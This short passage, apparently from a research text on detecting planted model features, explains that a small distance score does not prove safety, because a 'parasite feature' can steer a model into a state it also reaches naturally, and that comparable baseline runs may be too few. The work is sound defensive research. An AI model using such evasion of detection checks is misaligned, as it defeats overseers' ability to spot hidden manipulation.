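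A small distance doesn't prove safety either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that a parasite feature can move the model into a state it naturally reaches on other inputs. Comparing only runs with similar lists could reveal this, but there may be too few such runs for a reliable baseline.
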